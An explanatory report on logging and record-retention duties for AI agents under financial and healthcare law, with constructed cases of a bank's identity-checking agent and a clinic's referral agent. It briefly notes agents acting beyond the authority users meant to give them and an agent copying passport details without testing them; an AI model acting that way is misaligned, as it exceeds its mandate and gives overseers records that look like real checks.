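Anti-money-laundering law clearly covers the identity check that the AI Act may leave out. Under the AI Act, financial law also determines how long a bank keeps its logs. Banks must establish who their customers are, so that criminals cannot move money under false names, and they must keep proof. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for clerks and paper files. The rules are precise about what a bank must know about a customer, but much less precise about how anyone could later confirm that the check took place.

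Banks call the whole procedure "know your customer". First the bank identifies the customer by collecting details such as name, date of birth and address. It verifies these details against a passport, a credit agency's file or another source, and screens the name against official lists. Once the account is open, the bank monitors transactions for signs of crime. It also keeps records that let an authority retrace these steps. The constructed bank's agent identifies, verifies and screens customers, steps that lawyers group under "customer due diligence".

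### What a bank must keep, and for how long

Most countries' rules follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. Each country carries them out through its own laws (FATF, 2012). The FATF last updated them in June 2026. Under Recommendation 11, a bank's transaction records must be good enough to reconstruct each transaction and, if necessary, to serve as evidence in a prosecution.

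The US customer identification rule for banks is 31 CFR 1020.220, and its current text is in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will apply directly to banks in every member state from 10 July 2027.

| Rule | What the bank keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 11 | Transaction records | Five years after the transaction |
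| FATF Recommendation 11 | Due diligence records, account files, correspondence and the results of any analysis | Five years after the relationship ends |
| US rule | Name, address, date of birth and identification number | Five years after the account closes |
| US rule | Description of documents relied on, methods and results of other checks, and how the bank resolved discrepancies | Five years after the bank makes the record |
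| EU regulation | Copies of due diligence documents and information, assessments of suspicious activity, and transaction records | Five years after the relationship ends, or after the bank refuses the customer |

The two American retention periods can leave a gap in the records. If the bank in the constructed example were American and its agent opened an account on 10 January 2028, the bank could delete its description of the customer's passport in January 2033, even if the customer still used the account. In a dispute in 2034, the bank would still be required to have a record of who the customer claimed to be, but not of how it had checked.

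American rules also require little detail in the record of a passport check. The bank must note the document's type, number and place of issue, and any dates of issue and expiry. It must record its methods and results only if it used something other than documents, such as a comparison with a credit agency's data. An agent could copy every required detail from a scan without testing whether the passport was genuine, and the record would look the same as one from a careful check.

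A bank in the United States must collect a customer's details before it opens an account, but it may verify them within a reasonable time afterwards. A log showing that the account was opened before the details were verified therefore doesn't by itself prove a breach.

The European Union requires banks to keep copies, not just descriptions, and Article 77 forbids banks to redact them. A bank may keep a reference to the information instead of a copy if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can modify it. Oddly, Article 77 doesn't require that copies the bank stores itself be protected from modification. The rule on references would let the constructed bank leave the evidence with an outside identity-checking company, if that company stored it in a form that nobody could modify.

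Under Article 69, a bank must also answer a request from its national financial intelligence unit, the office that receives reports of suspicious activity, within five working days. In urgent cases, the deadline can be less than 24 hours. A harness log sorted only by time would make these deadlines difficult to meet, so the bank needs to be able to search it by customer.

Article 73 prohibits the bank from telling customers that it has assessed them for possible money laundering. If the man asks for the record of his account, the bank must leave out any such assessment, but an authority must be able to get the full record. Storing these assessments separately from the start is easier than separating them from the other entries later.

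### Which of these records an agent now produces

Apart from the applicant's own details and the screening company's answer, the constructed agent's run now produces nearly everything in the table about a new customer.

The American rule requires a bank to describe how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. Suppose an applicant gives the address as Flat 12, but the credit agency has Flat 21. The agent decides that this is a typing error and writes a sentence saying so. That sentence may be the only description the bank has. A careful bank would store the credit agency's reply with it.

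European law comes closer to requiring a log of the agent's work. Article 21(3) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires banks to record their due diligence actions and decisions, with supporting documents and justifications. The identity check is one of those actions, whether or not the agent is high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act might allow the hypothetical bank to delete its only proof of the check after six months, but the Regulation will prohibit this after July 2027.

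The duty extends to decisions that don't result in a report or an account. When a bank assesses whether a transaction is suspicious, Article 77 requires it to keep a record of the circumstances it considered and the result, even if it reports nothing. If an agent dismisses 500 alerts, the bank therefore needs 500 such records. For five years, the bank must also keep the files of applicants it refuses. These applicants never appear in the core ledger, so comparing the files with the ledger can expose a missing file for an account but not for a refusal.

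### Decisions that need a person

From 10 July 2027, a bank in the EU could not let the constructed agent open accounts on its own. Under Article 76(5), the European Union allows banks to make due diligence decisions with AI systems on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence.
- Any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer is subject to "meaningful human intervention". The same applies to decisions to do more or less checking.
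- The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

Article 76 does not define "meaningful" or name a record that would prove it. If an employee approves 300 applications in an hour, the bank will have 300 valid approvals but very little evidence that the employee considered them. A more convincing record would include what the employee saw, how long the file was open and how often that employee overruled the agent. It would also help if a system outside the harness recorded the approval.

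The third condition could help the man in the constructed example, but he does not clearly fit it, because the right belongs to the customer and his complaint is that he never became one.

Further detail may come from technical standards. AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, opened a consultation in February 2026 on draft standards, including one on customer due diligence. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *AMLA consults on draft RTS on CDD measures and triggers* gives 10 July 2026 as the deadline for sending the final drafts to the European Commission. A bank designing its agent's log now should check those standards before it chooses which fields to record.

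### When a vendor's agent does the check

A bank that uses a vendor's AI agent for identity checks stays liable for them. The American rule lets a bank rely on another institution's checks only if that institution has its own anti-money-laundering duties and a federal regulator, signs a contract, and certifies each year that it is doing the work. A software vendor does not normally meet those conditions. A bank can still use the vendor's agent, but as a tool for carrying out the bank's own duty. Joint guidance from American bank supervisors in June 2023 likewise states that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility.

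Article 18 of the EU regulation makes a bank fully liable for what its service providers do or fail to do. The bank must also be able to show supervisors that it understands the reasons for the provider's work and the method it uses. This is hard when the vendor treats its agent's instructions as a trade secret. The bank cannot outsource some tasks, including the decision to accept a customer. The vendor's agent may collect and compare documents, but someone at the bank has to make that decision.

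This makes the vendor contract itself important evidence. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* advises financial firms to write permitted actions, auditability and real-time monitoring rights into their contracts. Without such terms, a bank could be liable for a check when the only record of it belongs to a vendor with no duty to show it.

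### Rule 17a-4, the closest precedent

American securities law specifies in more detail than anti-money-laundering law how to store a record so that a regulator can trust it. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. If the constructed bank had a brokerage arm, the rule would cover that arm but not the bank's ordinary accounts.

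When the SEC changed the rule in 1997 to allow electronic storage, it required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, which the industry calls WORM ("write once, read many"). A firm also had to appoint a designated third party, an outsider with access to its electronic records. The third party promised regulators in writing to hand over the records if the firm did not.

In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative to WORM. A firm may now use an ordinary, editable system if it keeps a complete time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, which individual made it. It must also allow the firm to recreate the original record. The SEC made the change mostly because firms worked in databases that changed all day, then copied the contents into separate WORM archives that they used for little except compliance.

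The same amendment let firms replace the designated third party with one of their own senior executives, who makes a similar promise. Firms had complained about the cost and the security risk of giving an outsider standing access to their data. The complaint was reasonable, but an executive is no substitute for an outsider if the whole firm collapses or refuses to cooperate.

However, the old arrangement was weaker than it may sound, because the designated third party could open the firm's records but made none of its own. Rule 17a-4 also requires the storage system to verify automatically that its own processes are complete and accurate. This check can catch a record that goes missing on its way into storage, but not an action that the harness never recorded.

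For someone designing an agent's log, the audit-trail option is still the best model in financial law. It allows records to change but requires a history of each change. It fits agents imperfectly because it requires the identity of the individual who made the change. If an agent corrected a customer's address, a firm could name the agent, the employee who started the run or the account the harness used to log in. Recording all three takes little effort and avoids having to guess which one an examiner will want.

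### What FINRA has said about agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms under the SEC, publishes an annual report on what its examiners find. The 2026 edition was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

In that edition, FINRA (2025) warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and that agents may act beyond the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs, and recording which model version a firm used and when. In a separate passage on technology management, it recommends keeping log data from a broad set of sources.

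None of this is binding, since FINRA states at the start that the report creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. Snell & Wilmer is right that existing duties apply, but its phrase "supervisory reckoning" overstates the report's effect. FINRA's rules are meant to be neutral about technology, so a broker that has to supervise a task still has to supervise it when an agent does the work.

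In January 2026, FINRA was still asking member firms how they were approaching AI agents. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) describes the request, which Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, made in a post.

The next edition, which FINRA published on 7 December 2026, was more concrete. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it suggests detailed activity logs, narrow system access and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. A broker that followed this last suggestion would have little use for an agent like the constructed bank's, which opens accounts and sets their limits. The share of firms that told FINRA they use generative AI had doubled in a year, to 25%.

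The SEC's examiners may also reach the same records through anti-money-laundering reviews. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that their plans for 2027 include new reviews of this kind for broker-dealers. If an agent carried out a broker's customer checks, such a review would have to look at the agent's records.

### When a prompt or an agent's step becomes a record

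Brokers have to keep what the rules define as records, and lawyers disagree about how much of an agent's run that includes. In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a podcast by lawyers at Reed Smith, a guest from the archiving company Smarsh says the question has been open for two years. The uncertainty is real, although Smarsh has an interest in a broad answer because it sells archiving.

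Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep copies of the communications it sends and receives about its business, including internal memos, for three years. An AI agent's email to a customer clearly qualifies, since this requirement depends on what a message is about and not on who drafted it. A customer's exchange with a firm's chatbot should qualify for the same reason.

An employee's prompt is harder to classify. Diana and colleagues' guest asks whether it differs from a Google search, which firms do not usually archive as a communication. A prompt that asks what a bond is closely resembles a search, but "tell Mrs Jones that we are closing her account" is an instruction that the firm would have had to keep if the employee had sent it to a colleague. Sending it to an agent instead seems a poor reason to discard it.

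The rules are least settled on whether firms must keep records of an agent's intermediate steps, such as tool calls and discarded plans. The SEC explained in 2022 that the audit-trail requirement covers the records its rules require, not drafts that a firm would not otherwise have to keep. A firm could argue that intermediate steps are like drafts. That argument is convincing for an agent's early attempts at a greeting, but it fails when a step is the only proof that the firm did something it had to do, such as a query to an identity-checking service.

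Anti-money-laundering rules are less strict about the form of records. Under the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, banks may keep originals, copies or electronic records, and do not need a separate system for each duty. All records must be accessible within a reasonable time. If a bank makes no record of a covered transaction in the ordinary course of business, the general retention rules in the eCFR require it to prepare one in writing.

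A sensible rule of thumb, though not a legal test, is to ask whether deleting an item would leave a required fact without proof. By that rule, the hypothetical bank would have to keep the identity service's reply to its agent. Keeping every token of every run would be safer in one respect, but it would also give the bank far more personal data to protect and far more material to search when an authority asks a question.

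### Audit rights over technology suppliers

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives banks a right to inspect their suppliers. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers contracts for information and communication technology, which would normally include those for a hosted AI model or a vendor's agent.

Article 30 requires the strongest rights where the service supports a critical or important function. The contract must give the bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier. They may copy relevant documents on site, and the supplier must cooperate. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Large cloud companies serve thousands of banks, so in practice a bank may get a shared audit or a certificate instead of its own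 visit.

A right of access covers only the records the supplier still has, so the contract that grants it should also specify what the supplier must record and how long it must keep those records. The bank has to decide whether account opening is a critical or important function, because Article 30 guarantees these rights only for services that support such functions.

A 2024 delegated regulation under DORA requires financial firms to protect their logging systems against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access, to detect when logging fails, and to synchronise their clocks. The bank in the example therefore has to protect its log, though under financial law rather than the AI Act. The regulation does not prescribe a hash chain or a signature, and it lets the bank decide who is authorised.

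### What an examiner could ask

Suppose an examiner visits the hypothetical bank in October 2028, after the man has complained about the account opened on 10 January. The examiner could start with the risk assessment that the European Union requires before a bank introduces new technology. The bank must show this assessment on request, but it would find requests about the agent itself harder to meet.

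| The examiner asks for | What the rules settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The man's details and passport | The bank must still have them | Whether the stored copy shows that anyone tested the passport |
| Proof of the identity check | The bank must record its actions and decisions | Whether the agent's own statement is enough |
| The person who approved the account | Someone must have intervened meaningfully | What that person had to see or do |
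| The model version and instructions in use that day | FINRA suggests that brokers track versions | Whether this bank had to keep either |
| Every applicant refused in January | The bank must keep refusals for five years | How to show that the list is complete |
| Proof that nobody edited the log | The bank must protect it against tampering | Which method to use, and whether an outsider can test it |

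The bank can close some of these gaps itself by writing specific procedures. Both the American and the European rules require written procedures, and the EU regulation also requires an independent audit function or an outside expert to test them. An examiner will compare the bank's records with those procedures. Almost any log entry will appear to satisfy "the agent verifies the customer's identity". But if the procedure is "the agent opens no account until the identity service has returned a match, and the bank stores that reply with its reference number", the examiner can look for the reply in the customer's file and ask the service whether it sent one.

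## Find out what healthcare data contracts require

DORA makes EU banks write inspection rights into their contracts with technology suppliers. A clinic whose AI agent handles patient data has to look for such rights in a privacy contract. In the United States this is the business associate agreement required by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). In the EU it is the processor contract under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both are meant to keep patient data confidential, and they control in some detail who may receive it, but they leave most of the supplier's record-keeping to negotiation.

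### The American contract

HIPAA binds "covered entities", mainly health insurers and the clinics, hospitals and doctors that bill electronically. A "business associate" is an outside firm that creates, receives, keeps or transmits patient data for a covered entity. A vendor that hosts a clinic's agent is a business associate, and the model company that processes the agent's prompts normally is too.

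Two sections of the federal rules set the compulsory terms. Under section 164.314 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the supplier must agree to follow HIPAA's Security Rule, bind its subcontractors to it, and report any security incident it becomes aware of. Section 164.504(e) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) adds terms on how the supplier uses patient data. The supplier must give the clinic the information needed to tell patients who received their data, and must open its internal practices, books and records about that data to the federal health department (HHS).

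This term is the most useful one for anyone who doubts a supplier's log, because HHS is an outsider with the power to inspect. But it helps the clinic only if HHS decides to investigate. Neither section gives the clinic itself a right to audit the supplier or read its logs, so a clinic that starts from HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* should add that right.

HIPAA gives clinics little reason to inspect their suppliers. Under another part of section 164.504(e), which the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a clinic is at fault if it knew of a pattern of serious violations by its supplier and did not act. A clinic that never inspects its supplier is therefore less likely to learn of violations it would have to act on. HHS has also long advised that clinics need not monitor how their suppliers protect data.

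The clinic can see even less when its agent vendor uses another company's model. The vendor must obtain written assurances from the model company, but the clinic doesn't have to, and it may never see the contract between the two companies.

### What HIPAA requires in a log, and for how long

Section 164.312 requires clinics and their suppliers to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data. It doesn't specify which fields to record or what format to use. Unlike the AI Act's logging article, it requires examination as well as recording, so a clinic that stores its agent's log but never reads it has done only half of what the section requires.

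The same section limits access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights, so a clinic can, and should, grant an agent its own access. The clinic must also give each user a unique name or number. HIPAA defines a user as a person or entity, so one could argue that an agent is neither. But if the agent uses a doctor's login, the access log will wrongly show that the doctor opened the charts.

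HIPAA's integrity standard protects patient data from improper alteration or destruction. An agent's log that quotes a chart is patient data, so the standard covers it. But the technical check for unauthorised changes is only "addressable", meaning a clinic may use an alternative, or in some cases nothing, if it documents why that is reasonable. As with the AI Act, an edit by an administrator who has permission to change the log doesn't count as unauthorised.

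HIPAA's six-year retention rule, in section 164.316, covers a clinic's written security policies and procedures, along with any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires it to document, such as security incidents and their outcomes. The six years run from the date the document was created or last in effect, whichever is later. Vendors often describe this as a requirement to keep audit logs for six years.

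HIPAA does not explicitly say how long to keep the raw log of who or what opened a chart. An argument for six years is that recording activity is a way of documenting it. But section 164.312 uses "record" where other sections use "document", and the drafters seem unlikely to have meant every login event to be kept as long as a policy. Keeping logs for six years is cautious, but a clinic that tells an auditor the law requires this for every log line overstates the text. State laws on medical records may set other periods for anything that belongs in the chart.

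The breach rule gives a stronger reason to keep the log than the six-year rule does. If someone obtains or views patient data in a way that HIPAA does not permit, section 164.402 presumes a breach unless the clinic or supplier demonstrates a low probability that the data was compromised. One factor is whether anyone acquired or viewed the data. Suppose a faulty permission let an agent open 4,000 charts, but it opened only three. Without a trustworthy log, the clinic may have to notify all 4,000 patients rather than three.

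The definition of a breach excludes some good-faith mistakes by staff and by any "person" acting under the clinic's authority. It is unclear whether that exception covers software that opens the wrong chart.

### What a patient can find out

Section 164.528 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020), lets patients ask for a list of the disclosures of their data over the previous six years. Each item normally gives the date, the recipient, a brief description of the data and the purpose. Bricker Graydon explains that the clinic must document this information and keep a copy of any list it provides. The six-year period here does apply to records of individual events.

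The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and healthcare operations, which account for nearly everything a clinic's agent does. It won't include a referral to a specialist or a recording that the agent sends out for transcription. If the agent emails the referral to the wrong office, that disclosure belongs on the list, but the clinic can include it only if some record exists and someone has noticed the mistake.

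Congress voted in 2009 to extend the list to treatment, payment and operations for disclosures through electronic health records. In 2011 HHS proposed a related right to an "access report" naming everyone who had opened a patient's electronic record. Hospitals objected to the cost of the proposal, and in 2018 HHS announced plans to withdraw it.

*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new Privacy Rule cuts the deadline for giving patients their medical records from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days. HHS published the rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Clinics then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July 2027, and longer to amend some supplier contracts.

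A clinic whose vendor stores part of the chart, such as drafts that doctors have accepted, should therefore give the vendor a deadline well under 15 days. The right covers records used to make decisions about the patient, so an agent's log would usually fall outside it.

### The delayed plan for yearly verification

In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule. According to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, the proposal would require clinics to get written verification from each supplier, at least every 12 months, that its technical safeguards are in place. A subject-matter expert would have to analyse the supplier's systems, and the supplier would have to certify the result in writing.

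Cloud Security Alliance's *The HIPAA Security Rule Is About to Change* welcomes this, arguing that yearly questionnaires and signed agreements are "not evidence that a vendor's controls are operating". The Alliance, an industry body, publishes a widely used security questionnaire itself, so the criticism carries some weight. The paper also reports that HHS has for years cited poor oversight of vendors in enforcement cases, which is a warning to clinics that don't check their vendors. But the proposal does not require the expert to be independent of the supplier, so it would replace a questionnaire with a better-informed statement from the same party.

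The proposal is not law. HHS had planned to finish it in May 2026 but now projects July 2027, and has moved it from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) nevertheless takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least part of it. In November 2026 the EHR Association, a trade association for makers of health-record software, was still urging HHS to name the technical standards it has in mind, in either a final rule or a new proposal (*HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, 2026).

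Even if it took effect, the proposed HIPAA security rule overhaul would do little to help someone investigate an agent. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* links the proposal to the rise in cyberattacks and ransomware, and the proposed requirements cover security measures such as encryption and multifactor authentication. A vendor could pass the verification every year and still be unable to show which charts its agent opened on a given day.

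### The European contract

Under the GDPR, the clinic is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use patient data, and the supplier is a processor, which uses the data on the clinic's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between them. The supplier must process the data only on the clinic's documented instructions. For an agent, these would sensibly include limits on what it may read and where it may send data.

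Article 28(3)(h) gives the clinic two rights that HIPAA's contract lacks. The supplier must give the clinic all information necessary to demonstrate that the supplier meets its duties under the article, and must allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the clinic or an auditor the clinic appoints. One of the supplier's duties is to follow instructions, so the clinic has a good argument that these rights cover the agent's log. The argument is weaker if the supplier never made a log, because Article 28 does not list events that the supplier must record.

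The "records of processing activities" that Article 30 requires are an inventory, so they don't fill this gap, though people sometimes assume they do. A processor might record that it transcribes consultations for a clinic, and the entry would be the same whether it transcribed one that year or 50,000.

The clinic's own accountability duty, in Article 5(2), is more demanding. A controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles. If a regulator asks whether an agent read only the charts it needed, it is not enough for the clinic to say that it doesn't know what the vendor's systems did. The GDPR sets no retention period for logs that would answer the question, and its rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary is a reason to delete them sooner.

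The GDPR also regulates sub-processors, the suppliers' own suppliers, more closely than HIPAA does. A processor needs the clinic's written permission to use one. If that permission is general, the processor must tell the clinic about any change of sub-processors so that the clinic can object. The processor must impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor, and it stays fully liable to the clinic for what the sub-processor does. In an October 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that controllers such as the clinic should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor in the chain readily available.

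This arrangement is harder to maintain with agents because adding a tool is so easy. If an engineer at the vendor connects the agent to a new translation service, patient data may reach a company the clinic has never heard of by the next day. A clinic can catch this by comparing the outside services in the harness's log with its list of approved sub-processors. This works only if the log records the company behind each tool, not just a label such as "translate_text".

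### Health-record systems that must log access

The EU will soon require health-record systems themselves to keep a log. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) governs the European Health Data Space, which is meant to let health data move between countries. Article 25, as quoted by the health-data training firm Ringholm, requires every health-record system to include a standard logging component.

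HL7's *EU Health Data API*, a technical guide from the organisation that develops standards for exchanging health data, lists what the component must record about each access:

- the clinic, hospital or other party that had access
- the specific individual who did
- the categories of data
- the date and time
- where the data came from

This is more specific than what Article 12 of the AI Act requires of most high-risk systems, and the health-record system, which neither the agent nor its harness controls, would write the log. But the fields suit people reading records better than software reading them. The list has no field for an agent, so a manufacturer might record the doctor who started the run, or the account the agent used. The "categories of data" field may show that something opened the patient's allergies, but not which entry it saw. If the vendor copies charts into its own database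 so that the agent can search them faster, the health-record system will log the copying but none of the later reads.

The regulation has been in force since March 2025. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) gives 26 March 2027 as the date from which it generally applies, with further parts from 26 March 2029. The logging component belongs to the later group:

- 26 March 2029 for systems that handle patient summaries and electronic prescriptions
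- 26 March 2031 for systems that handle medical images, test results and discharge reports

From 2029, patients will also be able to see who has opened their data through the national access services for health professionals. This information will be available for at least three years after each access. It is similar to the access report that HHS abandoned. The European Commission presents the common logging requirements partly as a way to let manufacturers sell the same product in every member state.

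Until those dates, what the log contains depends on the product and on national law.

### A constructed case: the clinic's referral

In a hypothetical case, a clinic buys an agent from a vendor, which runs the harness on its own servers and hires two other companies, a transcription service and a model company. A fourth company supplies the clinic's health-record system.

On 6 March 2028 a patient tells her doctor that penicillin gives her a rash. The agent reads her chart and sends the recording of the consultation to the transcription service. It then uses the chart and the transcript to draft a referral to a surgeon. The doctor edits and signs the draft, and the signed version includes the line "no known allergies". In May the surgeon's team gives the patient penicillin, and she has a severe reaction.

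The allergy could have dropped out of the record at several points. The transcription service may have missed the sentence, or the model may have left it out. The doctor may have overwritten a correct line while editing. If an old chart entry said "no known allergies", the agent may have used that instead of the transcript. Each explanation points to a different party, and the evidence is spread across four suppliers.

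| Supplier | Its record of the referral | Minimum HIPAA contract | Article 28 contract | What the clinic usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-record company | Access to the chart, and perhaps each saved version of the referral | The patient's data, but no stated right to logs | Compliance information and audits | The access log, through the product itself |
| Agent vendor | The harness's log of tool calls, the transcript it received and the first draft | The patient's data, but no stated right to logs | Compliance information and audits | A certificate and a completed questionnaire |
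| Transcription service | The recording and the transcript, if it keeps them | Nothing direct, as its contract is with the vendor | Audit duties that the vendor must pass down | A certificate that the vendor forwards |
| Model company | The prompt and the draft, if it keeps them | Nothing direct, as its contract is with the vendor | Audit duties that the vendor must pass down | A standard security report |

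The security report is often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. Suppliers offer these reports because a model company, like the cloud companies that serve banks, can't open its data centres to every customer, and an inspector from one clinic might see another clinic's patient data. The European Commission's standard clauses for processor contracts let a controller take certifications into account when deciding whether to audit. But the clinic needs to know what happened to one particular sentence, and it can't learn that from a certificate covering how the company generally works.

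So the European clinic has a much stronger legal right than the American one but may still receive the same PDF, because many processor contracts require the customer to accept a report first and inspect only if the report is insufficient. This is acceptable for a clinic if the contract also entitles it to the log entries for a named patient on request, within a fixed number of days. Such an extract costs the vendor far less than an inspection, exposes no other clinic's data, and would be much more useful here.

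With the vendor's log and the saved versions of the referral, the clinic could probably clear or implicate the doctor. If the agent's first draft contained the allergy and the signed version doesn't, someone removed it before signing. If the first draft lacked it, the clinic has to check the transcript, and the suppliers' deletion terms affect whether the transcript still exists.

### When a supplier promises to keep nothing

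Clinics like zero-retention terms such as OpenAI's, under which a supplier deletes data as soon as it has processed it, because thieves cannot steal deleted data. The supplier must still comply with HIPAA, which applies to firms that receive patient data as well as those that store it.

Suppose that in the constructed case the transcription service and the model company both work on these terms. By May neither has any records left. The only remaining transcript is the copy in the vendor's harness log, and it doesn't mention penicillin. The service may have misheard the patient, or the harness may have shortened the transcript to fit the model's input limit and logged the shortened version. The vendor, which wrote the log, would much prefer the first explanation. Even if the clinic has a right to audit the transcription service, the service has no records left to inspect.

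The clinic can't easily confirm the deletion either. An inspector can read the supplier's settings and look for leftover files, but failing to find a copy doesn't prove that none exists. The clinic may therefore lose the evidence and still be unsure that the data is private.

The clinic can partly fix this by keeping the recording until the patient or the surgeon has had a reasonable time to find a mistake. Many clinics delete recordings once the doctor has signed the note, which is usually too early. Anyone with the recording can hear whether the patient mentioned penicillin, but not how the service interpreted what she said.

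To cover that, the contract can require the transcription service to delete the recording and the text but keep a signed receipt and send a copy directly to the clinic. The receipt would list the time, the request number, the software version and the hashes of what the service received and returned. If the transcript in the vendor's log matches the hash of the returned text, the harness did not shorten it, and the service missed the sentence. If the hashes differ, the clinic knows to question the vendor. The receipt contains no medical details, but a hash linked to a patient may still count as personal data and needs its own deletion date. Few standard contracts offer anything like this, so a clinic would have to negotiate it, and a small one may not succeed.

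Ending a contract can also destroy the evidence. Under HIPAA, the agreement must require the supplier to return or destroy patient data when the contract ends, if feasible, and the GDPR lets the controller choose between return and deletion. If the hypothetical clinic had changed vendors in April and chosen deletion, it would have lost the harness's log too, a month before anyone knew that the referral was wrong. A clinic leaving a vendor should first export the log and check that it can read the export without the vendor's software.

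## Turn each duty into a claim and list the fields it needs

The AI Act, financial law and healthcare contracts all require records of an agent's work, but they differ on almost every practical point.

| | EU AI Act | Anti-money-laundering rules | Healthcare contracts and the law behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps what | Providers and deployers keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems, if they control them | Banks keep due diligence documents and transaction records, and in the EU also their decisions | US: clinics and suppliers record activity in systems with patient data. EU: clinics must be able to show compliance |
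| How long | At least six months, but banks follow financial law | Five years, usually from the end of the relationship | US: six years for required documentation, with no explicit period for raw access logs. EU: no fixed period |
| Who may see it | National authorities, on a reasoned request | Supervisors and the financial intelligence unit | US: the health department. EU: the clinic, its auditor and the privacy regulator |
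| Is integrity required? | Not by the logging article | EU: yes for references kept instead of copies, and DORA requires protection of logs | US: yes for patient data, but the technical check is flexible. EU: a general duty of security |
| Is an outside check required? | Not for most Annex III uses, including credit assessment | Independent testing, which the bank's own staff may do | US: no. EU: the clinic may audit its supplier |

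The five years in the finance column are also close to a maximum. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a bank must delete the personal data when the period ends, unless other law allows it to keep the data or an authority orders up to five more years in a particular case. In the United States, eCFR's *Title 31* allows "bank personnel" to do the "independent testing", so the tester may be an insider. DLA Piper (2026) reports that an April 2026 proposal to rewrite the American programme rule keeps the testing requirement.

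None of these rules specifies which records would settle a dispute. An operator that logs whatever its software produces may satisfy the rules and still be unable to answer someone who says nobody checked his identity. It is safer to start with the statement that someone will later challenge and work out which fields are needed to check it.

### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao provides a method for doing this. A claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

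- the policy, with its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the required records, with the writer of each
- the decision rule, which fixes what evidence leads to which verdict

The auditor must be able to obtain the records, and must agree on the decision rule with the operator before reading any of them, so that neither side can choose a test after seeing the evidence. Zhao adapted these conditions from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard under which practitioners ask similar questions before accepting an engagement. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it does not specify a policy, period or record.

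An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on an auditable claim. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded action in scope followed the policy and there is evidence that no such action is missing from the records. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The verdicts therefore need very different amounts of evidence. One authenticated exception contradicts a claim about "every" email, even if half the other records are lost, while five thousand conforming emails don't support the claim if another email could have gone unrecorded. However, when the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval has to be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the approval could have been given but not recorded.

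Some popular claims go further than any evidence can support. An auditor can test "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" by checking the signatures and comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write. But Zhao rightly says that logs cannot be tamper-proof, since a seal makes changes detectable but does not prevent them. A buyer who sees this claim in a sales document should ask who or what writes the separate record used to check that the log is complete.

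### Approved emails in five states of evidence

Zhao applies the method to the hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Under the third version of the firm's policy, called P-7, the agent may email an attachment to an outsider only if a grant names both the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve that grant before the agent sends the email.

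The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to someone outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. Customers who read only the original statement might expect more than this, which is a good reason to publish the narrower version.

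| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, with an approval step switched on | March claim undecidable | Settings record no emails |
| Agent log, authorisation server and mail gateway agree on the email of 4 March | That email met P-7 | Three writers recorded the same recipient and file, and the approval came first |
| A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window on 6 March, a delivery, and no grant in a complete server log | March claim contradicted | The policy requires a grant, and none exists |
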